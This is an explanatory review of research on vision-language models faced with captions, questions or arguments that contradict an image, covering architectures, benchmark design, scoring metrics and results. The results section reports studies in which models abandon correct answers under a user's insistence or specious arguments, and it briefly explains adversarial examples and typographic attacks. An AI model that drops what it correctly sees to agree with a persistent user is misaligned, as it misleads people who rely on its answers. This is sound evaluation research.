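# When the Caption Contradicts the Image: Tests of Vision-Language Models and What They Show About Robustness

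## Vision-language models and the ways text can contradict an image

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text as input and produces text, or a score of how well the two match. People use these models to answer questions about photographs, read scanned documents, browse the web and help interpret medical images. The text that accompanies an image usually agrees with it, and researchers have built many tests of what happens when it does not.

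In the simplest test, researchers give a model a photo of a dog with the caption "a photo of a cat" and ask "What is in the image?" A person would answer "a dog", perhaps with a remark about the caption. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, tried this on four open models of seven billion parameters each, using pictures from standard image-recognition datasets and false labels drawn at random. Nearly every model was less accurate than it was with no caption. They also asked what the caption said, and two of the models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, lost far more accuracy on this question, often naming the object in the picture instead. The caption can therefore interfere with answers about the image, and the image with answers about the caption. Which effect is larger depends on the model.

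### How a model takes in an image

Most current models combine a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns them into vectors (lists of numbers). *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) copies the encoder design of the open-weight model Kimi K3. In its set-up, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 256 vectors, one for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels.

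A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of a fixed length, so the connector has to convert the encoder's output into that format. The connector can be as simple as the single matrix in LLaVA, the model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which converts each image vector to the length of a token vector. Qwen3-VL, a widely used open model described in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), uses a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of image vectors into one. Other designs compress the whole image into a fixed number of vectors, 64 in Flamingo and 32 in BLIP-2, according to the survey of connectors in *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026).

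The language model then receives the image vectors and the words of the caption and question as one sequence, and produces its answer one token at a time. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a training objective that scores the model only on the text it predicts, never on the image vectors. Nothing in that objective ranks the image above the caption when the two conflict. The model gets the same score for predicting the word "dog" whether it took the word from the pixels or from a sentence next to them.

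Developers also usually train the language model on text before connecting it to images. In the first stage of Qwen3-VL's training, the Qwen Team updated only the connector and kept the vision encoder and language model frozen, so the language model had already learned from text that bananas are yellow before it received any image. Researchers use the term "prior" for what a model expects before it processes the image.

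Not every model has this three-part design. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, compared eleven open models that use eight ways of getting an image into the language model. Llama 3.2, for instance, keeps the image out of the word sequence and feeds it to the language model through separate layers, while Fuyu has no vision encoder and takes in the patches almost raw. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, write that most modern models still build on a pretrained encoder. They extrapolate that models without one should catch up at around 10²² arithmetic operations of training, about a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses. If the extrapolation holds, the three-part design may not stay standard for long.

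LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and many later models reuse the same encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. The score for a match is the cosine similarity of the two vectors u and v:

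similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity between an image's vector and a caption's vector is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A training batch of N images and their N captions has N² possible pairings, of which N are real. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so the model had to distinguish each image's own caption from more than thirty thousand others.

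CLIP can classify images without any training on the classes. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat", and the model picks the caption most similar to the image. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, CLIP matched a well-known older network without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that network had trained on.

The false caption on the dog picture is hardly a problem for CLIP. Its two encoders work separately, so the caption cannot alter the picture's vector and just gets a low similarity score. It can be a problem for models like LLaVA, where caption and picture sit in one sequence and either can supply the answer.

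### Four places for the contradiction

The information that contradicts an image can come from a false caption, the question, the image itself, or the model's own prior.

The text paired with an image may be a five-word caption or a whole passage. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) paired images with descriptions that openly misstate what the images show. A model could answer the question from the description alone, but its answer would be wrong.

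A question can also contradict an image without asserting anything. "What colour is the cat's collar?" assumes that there is a cat. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (2025) uses a similar case, in which the text assumes a cat but the image shows only a dog. It also includes wrong attributes (a green apple described as red) and wrong positions (a cat on the floor described as on the table). In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models ten-turn conversations in which the user kept misdescribing something in the picture. The models corrected a wrong identity about 56% of the time, a wrong attribute 41% and a wrong location only 15%. The gap between identity and attribute did not hold when the false words were chosen differently, but the rate for location stayed low. Ma and colleagues do not count every missing correction as a mistake. If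 someone calls a train a bus and asks what colour it is, a model that answers "blue" may be cooperating or may have missed the error, and the answer alone does not show which.

Text can also appear in the image itself, on a sign or a sticker. Putting misleading text there is called a typographic attack. If someone props a card reading "cat" against a dog, the word reaches the model through the vision encoder, along with the rest of the image.

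A model's prior, meaning what it has learned to expect, can mislead it about an image even without false text. For example, a model asked to count the legs of a five-legged dog in a photograph may answer four. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports such a test on five models, using images of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. The models counted correctly 2.12% of the time, and 94% of their wrong answers gave the usual number for the animal. Later models still have this problem. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 was right on 15.1% of altered images in a counting task, and 84.5% of its answers followed the prior.

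The measured strength of priors depends on the test, so those figures can't be taken as general. Vankadaru and DuTell used other odd images, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot, and kept only the items on which a model gave the expected answer without an image. When shown the images, the eleven models they tested favoured the answer that matched the image in 64 to 82% of cases. The comparison is loose because Vankadaru and DuTell scored two candidate answers against each other, while the leg-counting test took whatever number the model gave. Still, part of the gap is probably because a large eagle is easier to see than a bird's thin third leg.

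If results vary this much within one kind of conflict, there is little reason to expect them to carry over to another, and two experiments show that they may not. In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested models on photographs containing, say, a newspaper but no magazine. When asked whether there was a magazine, models answered correctly 78% of the time. When asked where the magazine was in the same photograph, they rejected the false premise only 43.5% of the time. (Both figures are averages over ten models, five of which were also run in a reasoning mode.) A model that answers the direct question correctly can therefore still accept the same falsehood when a question presupposes it.

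In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave thirteen models a passage that contradicted what the model had answered from memory, either as ordinary text or as a picture of the same text. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the passage two and a half times as often when it came as a picture. On the other dataset, a small LLaVA model followed the picture half as often as the text. GPT-4o followed the picture more often on one dataset and the text more often on the other. A model's response to a misleading caption may therefore be a poor guide to its response to a misleading sign.

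There is also some evidence from inside the models. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated conflicts between image and text, image and prior, and text and prior, then trained a simple classifier to identify the active type from a model's internal state. Where the classifier detected a conflict, it identified the type correctly in 81 to 99% of cases, and image–prior conflicts were the hardest to identify. This is weaker support than the behavioural results, because a classifier can also pick up on differences in wording or subject between the sets of examples. In one of the models, the method classified a quarter of the image–text conflicts as image–prior conflicts, so the types are not wholly separate.

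### What robustness means here

A model is robust to a change in its input if the change doesn't make its answers worse. Deng and colleagues use the word in this sense when they ask whether corrupting the accompanying text makes models less accurate on visual questions. For Lee and colleagues, a robust model gives the same answer to the same content whether it arrives as text or as an image, so a model could be robust in their sense and still be wrong every time.

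Robustness in the accuracy sense requires a right answer, which a conflict between text and image does not always provide. If the question is "What is in the image?", the right answer is the dog. In an example from *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026), the question is the colour of the sky, which a passage describes as overcast and grey but a photograph shows as blue. Barua and colleagues treat neither answer as correct and measure only which one the model prefers. A preference for text in such a test is a failure of robustness only when the task requires an answer based on the image.

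Hua and colleagues name faulty sensors, human mistakes and deliberate attacks as causes of conflicts between text and images, and these causes require different tests.

An ordinary error is a wrong caption attached by accident. Nobody chose it to fool the model, so a random sample of wrong captions gives a fair idea of how often such accidents do harm.

Degraded input means an image with blur, noise or poor light, which gives the model less evidence but adds no new contradiction. Barua and colleagues found that blurring the image moved models towards the answer in the text. That is not obviously a fault, since someone who can barely make out the animal in a picture has good reason to consult the caption. Vankadaru and DuTell found that resizing can hide the effect of degradation. Some models shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels a side before the encoder receives it, which removes most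 of the blur and can make a model look more robust than it is. On three such models, blur and noise seemed to make almost no difference until Vankadaru and DuTell applied them after the resizing, when a clear effect appeared.

Deliberate attacks are different because someone searches for an input that will make the model err. An input altered on purpose in this way is called an adversarial example. In the best-known kind, the attacker takes an image, such as a photograph of a dog, and works out which tiny adjustment to each pixel would make a wrong answer, such as "cat", more likely. The attacker applies the adjustments and repeats the process, keeping every change within a limit too small for people to notice. Random noise of the same size usually has no effect, so good results on noisy images are little evidence that a model can resist attacks. The usual defence is adversarial training,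 which includes these altered inputs in the model's training.

Attackers can use text too, and an attack differs from an ordinary error in how the text was chosen. The caption "a photo of a cat" might be a clerk's mistake or the most effective of a thousand captions that an attacker tried. Tests with one false caption per image estimate the harm from mistakes, but they don't show the most harm a persistent attacker could cause.

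### Early history

The worry that models answer from words and neglect the picture predates today's models. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed the task of visual question answering, in which a system answers a free-form question about an image, and released about 760,000 questions on 250,000 images. Models soon scored well, partly because they could guess many answers from the wording of the questions. The people who wrote the questions had been looking at the images, so they mostly asked about things that were there. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, pointed out that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87% without the image.

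Their remedy became version 2.0 of the dataset in 2017. For each question, they showed annotators 24 images similar to the original and asked them to pick one that gave the question a different answer. A model that ignores the image will answer the same way for both, so it must get at least one wrong. The model that won the 2016 competition on the task dropped from 60.4% to 54.2% accuracy when tested on the new pairs. Training on them raised its accuracy to 59.1%, partly because there was twice as much data.

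The new dataset excluded questions with false premises, because Goyal and colleagues told annotators to choose images on which any premise in the question held true. Separate work addressed those questions. *Question Relevance in VQA* (2016) describes a detector that recognised them with 74% accuracy. The dataset also had gaps because annotators found no suitable image for 22% of the questions. One of these was "What color is the banana?", since every banana in the 24 photographs on offer was yellow. Ordinary photographs that contradict a prior are hardest to find when the prior is strongest, so later researchers have had to edit or generate the images they needed.

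## How the tests are built and scored

Writing a false description of a photograph is easier than producing a photograph that defies expectations, so most tests keep an existing image and question and change only the accompanying text. The test that Deng and colleagues published in March 2025 is worth following step by step because later researchers have reused its passages or disputed its conclusions.

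### One test from start to finish

Deng and colleagues started from 5,500 questions that already had an image and a correct answer. They took 1,000 each from VQAv2, the rebalanced dataset of 2017; DocVQA, which contains questions about scanned documents; and MathVista, which contains math problems with figures. The remaining 2,500 came from a collection of phishing pages. For these, the model receives a screenshot of a web page and its HTML code and has to name the brand the page belongs to.

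They then gave each question three texts, for a total of 16,500 test items. The matched text supports the correct answer, the corrupted text supports a wrong one, and the irrelevant text is unrelated to the question.

GPT-4o wrote the matched and corrupted texts for the first three sources. It received the image, the question and the answer, and was told to write two short descriptions with similar sentence structure, which makes the false one harder to spot by its style. The matched text had to let a reader answer correctly without the image, and the corrupted text had to lead the reader to a completely wrong answer. For a question about which green vegetable is on a pizza, the two texts are identical except that the matched one has "green pepper slices" and the corrupted one has "green broccoli florets". The irrelevant texts are random passages from Wikipedia, such as part of a Kentucky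 lawyer's biography for the pizza question.

For the web pages, the researchers inserted a sentence naming an invented brand, MobrisPremier, into the HTML and left the rest of the text in place. In their published example, that text still names the real brand, Adobe, so a model that used only the HTML could give either answer. This contradiction is weaker than the one in the broccoli example, so low text reliance on the web pages is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

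A false description is useful in a test only if it would mislead a model that relied on it. To check this, Deng and colleagues removed the image and had three models answer from the text alone. The corrupted descriptions were misleading, though not on every question. On VQAv2, GPT-4o answered 90% of questions correctly from the matched text, 18% from the corrupted text and 19% from the irrelevant text.

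GPT-4o got only 78% right with the image and no added text, less than with the matched text and no image. This is unsurprising, because the model that wrote the descriptions was given the correct answer. A truthful description is therefore more useful than the photograph on this dataset, which matters when judging a model that relies on descriptions.

Without matched texts, a model could get a perfect result on a test of resistance to false texts by ignoring all accompanying text, even though such a model would be useless for work that depends on reading text and images together. A model that uses text well should answer more questions correctly with a correct description than without one, whereas a model that ignores text gains nothing from it. Using correct text while resisting false text is hard because the matched and corrupted texts are alike in style, so a model has to compare them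 with the image to tell them apart. If it can't make out the image well enough to answer the question, it often can't tell which description to trust either.

### Other ways to write the false text

Hua and colleagues put random false labels into their captions, which required no language model. This makes the test easy to build and leaves no doubt that the caption is wrong, but, as they point out, it produces conflicts that would rarely occur by accident, such as a picture of a car with the caption "an image of a horse". One of their five datasets is subtler and pairs photographs of birds with the wrong colour.

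Hua and colleagues also specify in each question whether it is about the image or the caption, so the correct answer for the same pair depends on which source the question names. This can reveal that a model neglects the caption, which a test with questions only about images would miss. For comparison, they also ran each model with only the relevant source present.

Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko (2025) designed *CLASH* around small, plausible contradictions. They took photographs from COCO, a large collection of captioned everyday scenes, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash change exactly one element of each caption, such as an object (a snowboarder becomes a skier) or an attribute (orange becomes blue). Gemini then wrote a question about that element without hinting at an error. Automatic checks removed synonyms, vague words such as "several" and matters of opinion such as "beautiful", and a human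 annotator accepted or rejected each test item. This produced 1,289 test items and about 15,000 more for training. *CLASH* changes the captions rather than the pictures because edited pictures often look unnatural, and a model might react to that instead of the contradiction.

In MMMC, the dataset from *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, the false information is in the question. The definitions compare the objects, attributes and relationships in the text with those in the image. An object conflict exists when the text contains an object that the image lacks:

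Obj(text) ⊈ Obj(image)

In an attribute conflict, the image contains every object in the text but with different attributes, and in a relationship conflict, the objects are all there but are related differently. The questions came from Visual Genome, a dataset that lists what each image contains. GPT-4o mini replaced part of each question with something that conflicts with the list. A language model also wrote the desired answer, such as "The image does not contain a ball", without access to the image, because a model that had the image might itself hallucinate the ball. Human annotators then checked the items, which matters because an object missing from the list may still be in the image. The finished dataset has 20,000 items, 2,000 of them for testing.

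An object conflict of this kind often doesn't include a competing answer. The question "What color is the ball?" assumes there is a ball but doesn't name a color, so a model that accepts the premise has to make one up. MMMC can therefore measure how often a model accepts a false premise, but not how often it prefers one stated answer to another.

In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) replaced the description with an argument. To build their dataset, ConText-VQA, they started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions that need some outside knowledge and kept the 920 that all eleven models in their study answered correctly. For each question, they chose the wrong option the models were most confident in and had Gemini 2.5 Pro argue for it using repetition, specious reasoning, a claim to expertise or emotional language. In one example, the argument cites the "lack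 of motion blur" as evidence that a flying bird is sitting. In another version of the same argument, the speaker is a "seasoned data scientist" with image analysis tools. The conversation continues for up to four rounds.

This test measures more than reliance on text, because the false statement comes from a user who insists on it. A model may give in because its training rewarded agreement, regardless of what it extracted from the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the eleven models tested, so it faced arguments it had written itself.

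Some tests use drawings and plots instead of photographs. *Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) introduces five datasets, several of which pair a mathematical object with a picture of it. One pairs a drawing of a network with a table of its connections. Another pairs the plot of a function with its formula. Multiplying every coefficient in the formula by minus one turns a convex function into a concave one, so the formula no longer matches the unchanged plot. Each item has a measure of difficulty, such as the number of connections in the network, which lets the researchers check whether models switch between following the text and following the image as the problem gets harder.

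### Images that defy expectations

WHOOPS is an early collection of images that contradict a model's prior. Its designers used image generators such as Midjourney to make images that deliberately violate common sense, as Lin, Su and colleagues explain in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026). Visual CounterFact, the dataset from *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), contains images of objects whose visible attributes conflict with the ones a model has memorised, such as a familiar object in the wrong colour.

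Overriding a weak prior is a small achievement, so Vankadaru and DuTell, who used conflicts from both collections, measured how strong the prior was for each item. They asked the model each question without the image and recorded how much higher a probability it assigned to the expected answer than to the one the image supports.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, set out formal conditions for a good item. For a question Q and an image I,

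- P(expected answer | Q) should be high
- P(correct answer | Q) should be low
- P(correct answer | Q, I) should be high

so that the image has to change the answer. One item shows a football in the shape of a ring. The probabilities are meant to be those of a human reader, so the conditions guided the choice of questions and did not serve as numerical cut-offs. Images that satisfied them were hard to get, and Luo and colleagues sometimes had to generate hundreds to find one that fitted.

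Luo and colleagues' dataset, ViLP, has 300 questions with three images each. The expected answer is right for one image and wrong for the other two, so a model that ignores the images can get at most a third of the 900 items right. They also precede each question with a "distractor fact" that points to the expected answer. This makes the test harder, but a model's score can't separate errors caused by the distractor from errors caused by the model's prior.

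In *V-FAT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) address this problem with three levels. They took odd images from two earlier datasets and turned each image and question into six items, one multiple-choice and one open-ended at each level, which made 4,026 items in total.

- Level 1 pairs an odd image with a neutral question, so only the prior opposes the image.
- Level 2 pairs an ordinary image with a prompt that asserts something false about it.
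- Level 3 pairs an odd image with a prompt that asserts what the model would have expected anyway.

If models do much worse at level 3 than at level 1, the false prompt has added to the effect of the prior. A difference between levels 2 and 3 is harder to interpret, because the images differ and because the ordinary images at level 2 agree with the prior, which helps the model resist the false prompt.

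### What the controls establish

Questions can give away their answers. Lin and colleagues generated odd images for a dataset called ContraSense and had to remove questions such as "What color is the green tiger in the image?" Researchers usually detect such leaks with a no-image control, in which the model gets the question without a usable picture.

Lin and colleagues replaced every picture with random noise. On average, models still answered more than 95% of commonsense questions about ordinary scenes correctly, but they did far worse on the corresponding questions about odd scenes. A high score on ordinary scenes is therefore poor evidence that a model has used the picture.

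But a model that fails without the image does not necessarily use the right part of it. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on three standard benchmarks. Without an image, all seven fell to roughly the level of guessing. The researchers then took questions that asked whether an object was in the picture, kept those where it was, and blacked out only that object. Qwen3-VL-8B still answered "yes" 94% of the time, down from 99%. The black silhouette may have given the object away, but a black box over the whole area only lowered the figure to 84%. When the researchers replaced the object with a different one, six models still answered "yes" in 27 to 63% of cases.

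The surroundings probably explain much of this. A bathroom makes a toothbrush likely, whether or not one is visible. In a conflict test, a model can therefore get credit for following the image when it has guessed the object from the setting.

Another control accounts for models that can't interpret the image. If a model can't identify the vegetable on the pizza, the answer "broccoli" is little evidence that it prefers text. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by keeping only questions that every model answered correctly before the persuasion began. The disadvantages are that the remaining questions are easy and that the set depends on which models were chosen.

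Pezeshkpour and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered correctly when image and text agreed. This is a weaker filter, because the model may have got the right answer from the text. To measure preference, Deng and colleagues used every question on which the model gave one answer from the image alone and a different one from the text alone, whether or not either answer was correct.

### From answers to scores

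This last choice is the basis of the text preference ratio. The model answers each question three times, with the image, with the text and with both. Among the questions where the first two answers differ, let p_text be the share where the model's answer with both sources equals its text-only answer, and p_image the share where it equals its image-only answer. Then

text preference ratio = p_text / (p_text + p_image)

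The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the text nor the image. Suppose that in 100 conflicts a model follows the text 20 times, the image 50 times and neither 30 times. The ratio is 20/70, or 29%, which suggests that the model mostly follows the image, but it does so only half the time.

To measure the damage to correctness, Deng and colleagues used a second score:

normalized accuracy = accuracy with the added text / accuracy with the image alone

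The two scores can give very different impressions. With corrupted text on VQAv2, Qwen2-VL-7B had a text preference ratio of only 29%, but its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 50.8%, a normalized accuracy of 59%. Molmo-7B-D had a text preference ratio of 59% and ended up with nearly the same accuracy, 49.3%. Many of Qwen2-VL's answers probably matched neither source. Some may have failed to match only because Deng and colleagues compared answers by exact match, which treats "pepper" and "green pepper" as different.

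The ratio also doesn't reflect which answer is correct. With matched text, a high ratio can be good, because the text may be correcting the model's mistakes.

Normalized accuracy also has a weakness, because it favors models that had low accuracy to begin with. On MathVista, corrupted text reduced LLaVA-NeXT-34B's accuracy from 34.0% to 21.7%, a normalized accuracy of 64%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 55.4% to 28.9%, a normalized accuracy of 52%. LLaVA-NeXT-34B looks more robust by this measure, but Qwen2-VL-7B still answered more questions correctly with corrupted text.

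Deng and colleagues also averaged accuracy over the three kinds of text, so a model can raise its score by using good descriptions as well as by resisting bad ones. GPT-4o averaged 79.6% on VQAv2, compared with 78.4% without added text. Its gains from the matched texts barely outweighed its losses from the corrupted ones, so it would have done almost as well by ignoring all added text.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues instead calculate a bias score by subtracting the percentage of answers that follow the text from the percentage that follow the image, which gives +30 in the example above. If the model had followed the image in 5% of its answers, the text in 2% and neither in 93%, the ratio would still be 29%, but the bias score would drop to +3. A score near zero can mean that the model follows both sources equally often or that it follows neither.

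V-FAT's Visual Robustness Score combines accuracy with resistance, the share of answers that avoid the wrong answer the text suggests:

Visual Robustness Score = 2 × accuracy × resistance / (accuracy + resistance)

If the image's answer is correct, the model in the example has an accuracy of 0.5 and a resistance of 0.8, so it scores 0.8/1.3, or 62%. A model that was right 50 times and followed the text the other 50 times would score 50%.

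The score counts a correct answer the same however the model reached it, so it can't penalise lucky guesses, although Wang and colleagues present it as a way to do so. A correct answer always avoids the trap, so resistance is at least as high as accuracy, and the score, which is the harmonic mean of the two, can't be lower than accuracy. In effect, the score gives partial credit for mistakes that don't follow the text. If the only options are the correct answer and the trap, every mistake follows the text and the score equals accuracy.

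ConText-VQA's score is the share of the 920 questions that a model still answers correctly after a given number of rounds of persuasion. Zhang and colleagues stop the conversation about a question as soon as the model abandons the correct answer, so the score can only stay level or fall. The score after four rounds therefore counts a question as failed if the model abandoned the correct answer in any round, even if it would have returned to that answer later.

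ContraSense is strict in another way, because Lin and colleagues give a model credit for an image only if it answers all six questions about that image correctly. A model that answered each question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 53% (0.9⁶).

The answer format can affect a score as much as the scoring formula does. On CLASH, GPT-4.1 Mini detected 14% of the contradictions when it had to choose from a list and 40% when it could answer freely. Free answers are harder to grade. V-FAT and MMMC use another language model as a judge, which may make mistakes. Luo and colleagues don't need a judge because they ask for single words and check them against a list of synonyms.

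### Which answer counts as right

Several of these researchers use the example of a medical image with a mistaken report, but they disagree on what the model should do. Zhang and colleagues think it should prioritize the scan. Popordanoska and colleagues treat both sources as valid and want the model to flag the contradiction so that a person can review it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also think the model should ideally report the conflict. Hua and colleagues think the model should describe the image if asked about the image and repeat the caption if asked about the caption.

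These choices have large effects on the scores. A hypothetical model that interprets images perfectly and ignores any accompanying text illustrates this.

| Test | Answer counted as right | Result for a model that ignores the accompanying text |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | The correct answer about the image | No loss from false text, no gain from true text |
| Zhang and colleagues (ConText-VQA) | The correct answer about the image | 100% |
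| Hua and colleagues | What the named source shows | Full marks on the image, failure on the caption |
| Popordanoska and colleagues (CLASH) | "Conflicting information – cannot answer" | About zero |
| Pezeshkpour and colleagues | A report of the mismatch | +100, the largest possible image bias |

Most users would probably want a model to flag the contradiction, but not all the tests allow it. For VQAv2, Deng and colleagues told models to answer with a single word or phrase, which leaves no room to mention that the description is wrong. In the multiple-choice version of CLASH, choosing the correct option means agreeing both that the sources conflict and that the question has no answer. A model that detected the conflict but answered from the photograph, because the question was about the photograph, would lose the point. The option also reveals that a conflict is possible, so this version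 is a less convincing test of whether models notice contradictions unprompted.

CLASH needs its own control, because a model that always reported a conflict would get full marks. When Popordanoska and colleagues tested models they had trained on the dataset, they used the original, truthful captions to check for false alarms.

A more basic objection to counting the image's answer as right is that captions are usually true, so trusting them can be reasonable. Suppose that captions are right 95% of the time and that a model interprets images correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. The caption is right and the model's interpretation wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. When exactly one of them is right, it is the caption 83% of the time. A model that followed the caption in every disagreement would usually be right, but it would score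 zero on a test made up only of false captions.

The objection is weaker when the image is clear. If the model interprets images correctly 99% of the time, the same calculation gives only a 16% chance that the caption is right rather than the model's reading of the image. The objection is therefore weak against ConText-VQA, where every model had already answered every question correctly from the image. It is stronger against the VQAv2 part of the test by Deng and colleagues, where a truthful description was a better guide than the photograph.

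One way to answer the objection is to tell the model what to do. Deng and colleagues put a sentence before the text warning that it might contain errors, reasoning that even people may not know which source to trust. In their instructions for the web pages, they also call the screenshot the primary information and mention possible adversarial attacks. But a warning to be careful doesn't specify how careful to be, so the questions that Hua and colleagues use are a better answer. When a question asks what is in the image, the general reliability of captions doesn't justify naming the animal in the caption.

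Barua and colleagues reply by dropping the idea of a correct answer. They score each of 2,765 conflicts by the log-odds of the two candidate answers:

s = log [P(text's answer) / P(image's answer)]

A positive score means that the model gives the text's answer a higher probability than the image's, a negative score means the reverse, and zero means that the two are equally probable. If the text's answer has a probability of 0.2 and the image's has 0.5, the score is log(0.2/0.5), or about −0.92.

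They also vary the quality of the evidence, pairing six levels of image blur with six levels of random word replacement in the passage, for 36 combinations. They criticize earlier tests for holding the evidence fixed. Such a test can show that a model chose the text's answer 80% of the time, but not whether the passage was stronger evidence or the model gave text too much weight. The log-odds score compares only two answers, so it can't detect when a model would have pointed out the contradiction.

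A test can vary the evidence and still have a standard of correctness. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares the weight that six models give to an image with the weight an ideal observer would give it, in a task where the text states a numerical interval. For all six, the weight on the image rose when the ideal observer's did. But between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated interval. An average weight of 0.3 on the image can therefore come from a model that uses only the text on most trials and only the image on the rest.

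## What the tests have found

False text lowers the accuracy of most vision-language models that researchers have tested, but by very different amounts. Deng and colleagues found a wide range among ten models from 2024. The table gives their results on VQAv2, the part of their test with ordinary photographs. The text preference ratios are for the false descriptions.

| Model | Accuracy, image alone | Accuracy, false description added | Text preference ratio |
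|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 52% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3% | 49.3% | 59% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 68% |
| Phi-3.5 | 75.7% | 35.2% | 74% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 81.0% | 37.6% | 74% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 86% |

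### How much accuracy models lose

LLaVA-NeXT-7B lost almost two-thirds of its accuracy, falling to 28.7%. That is not far above the 16 to 19% that three other models scored with only the false description and no image. GPT-4o lost less than eight points. Claude Sonnet gained 1.3 points, but a difference that small on 1,000 questions could easily be chance, so it is not evidence that false text helps.

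Deng and colleagues conclude that open models rely on text more than proprietary ones. That holds on average, but Claude Haiku had the second-highest ratio in the table and the open Qwen2-VL-7B had the third-lowest. Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini are the small, cheap versions of their families, so a divide between small and large models fits the results about as well as one between open and proprietary models.

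Photographs were also the easy case for the best models. GPT-4o lost 11 points on scanned documents and 18 on math problems with figures, and Claude Sonnet lost 7 on the math problems. LLaVA-NeXT-7B fell from 53.6% to 10.0% on documents. (On the phishing pages, where the false text was weaker, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet lost nothing.)

Qwen2-VL-7B had a text preference ratio of 29% with false descriptions and only 13% with true ones. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can't tell good text from bad, but that is doubtful. True descriptions raised its accuracy from 85.5% to 92.8%, so it was using them more than a ratio of 13% suggests. The exact-match rule probably missed many of the answers based on them.

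A user who argues for the wrong answer lowers accuracy more than a false description does. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven models on ConText-VQA, where all of them started at 100% by design, and found that average accuracy fell to 51.7% after a single persuasive message. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave the right answer 85% of the time, GPT-4o 70% and GPT-4o mini 16%. In the test by Deng and colleagues, GPT-4o lost 8 points and GPT-4o mini 18, compared with 30 and 84 on ConText-VQA. The two tests use different questions and formats, but the gap is large enough to suggest that models give in to a user who argues with them for reasons beyond trust in text.

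Specious reasoning lowered accuracy the most on average, to 43.5%, and emotional language lowered it the least, to 61.5%. Models had quite different weaknesses. GPT-4o was right at least 80% of the time against reasoning, claims to expertise and emotional language, but only 26% of the time when the user simply insisted on the wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 59% of the time against insistence and 10.5% against reasoning. Additional rounds of argument had little further effect on the strongest models. After four rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 79% of the time and GPT-4o 67%.

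The losses in V-FAT are much smaller. Wang and colleagues tested twelve models, most of them from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The fairest comparison is between odd images with a neutral question (level 1) and with a false prompt (level 3). The false prompt lowered average accuracy from 74% to 70% on multiple-choice questions and from 67% to 58% on open-ended ones. All twelve models did worse on the open-ended questions, but on the multiple-choice questions Gemini 3 Flash improved from 92% to 95%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 66% to 55%.

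Some models did worst when the prompt misdescribed an ordinary picture and the question was open-ended. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, correctly answered 74% of the multiple-choice questions with such prompts but only 40% of the open-ended ones. But the open-ended questions require the model to explain the scene under the false premise, so a model that accepts the premise is partly following instructions. The multiple-choice scores are better evidence of whether a model can resist misleading text.

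### What makes models rely on text more or less

Telling a model to focus on the image helps a little. When Deng and colleagues changed the instruction from "focus on the text" to "focus on the image", Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference ratio fell only from 16.8% to 14.2%. When the descriptions were false, the same instruction to focus on the image raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 28.7% to 34.3%, recovering about a tenth of the accuracy the model had lost.

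Zhang and colleagues told four proprietary models to examine the image carefully and make sure their answers agreed with it. This instruction raised each model's average accuracy after one round of persuasion by 4 to 9 percentage points. It helped most against plain insistence, where GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 17% to 33%, compared with a rise from 14% to 18% against specious reasoning.

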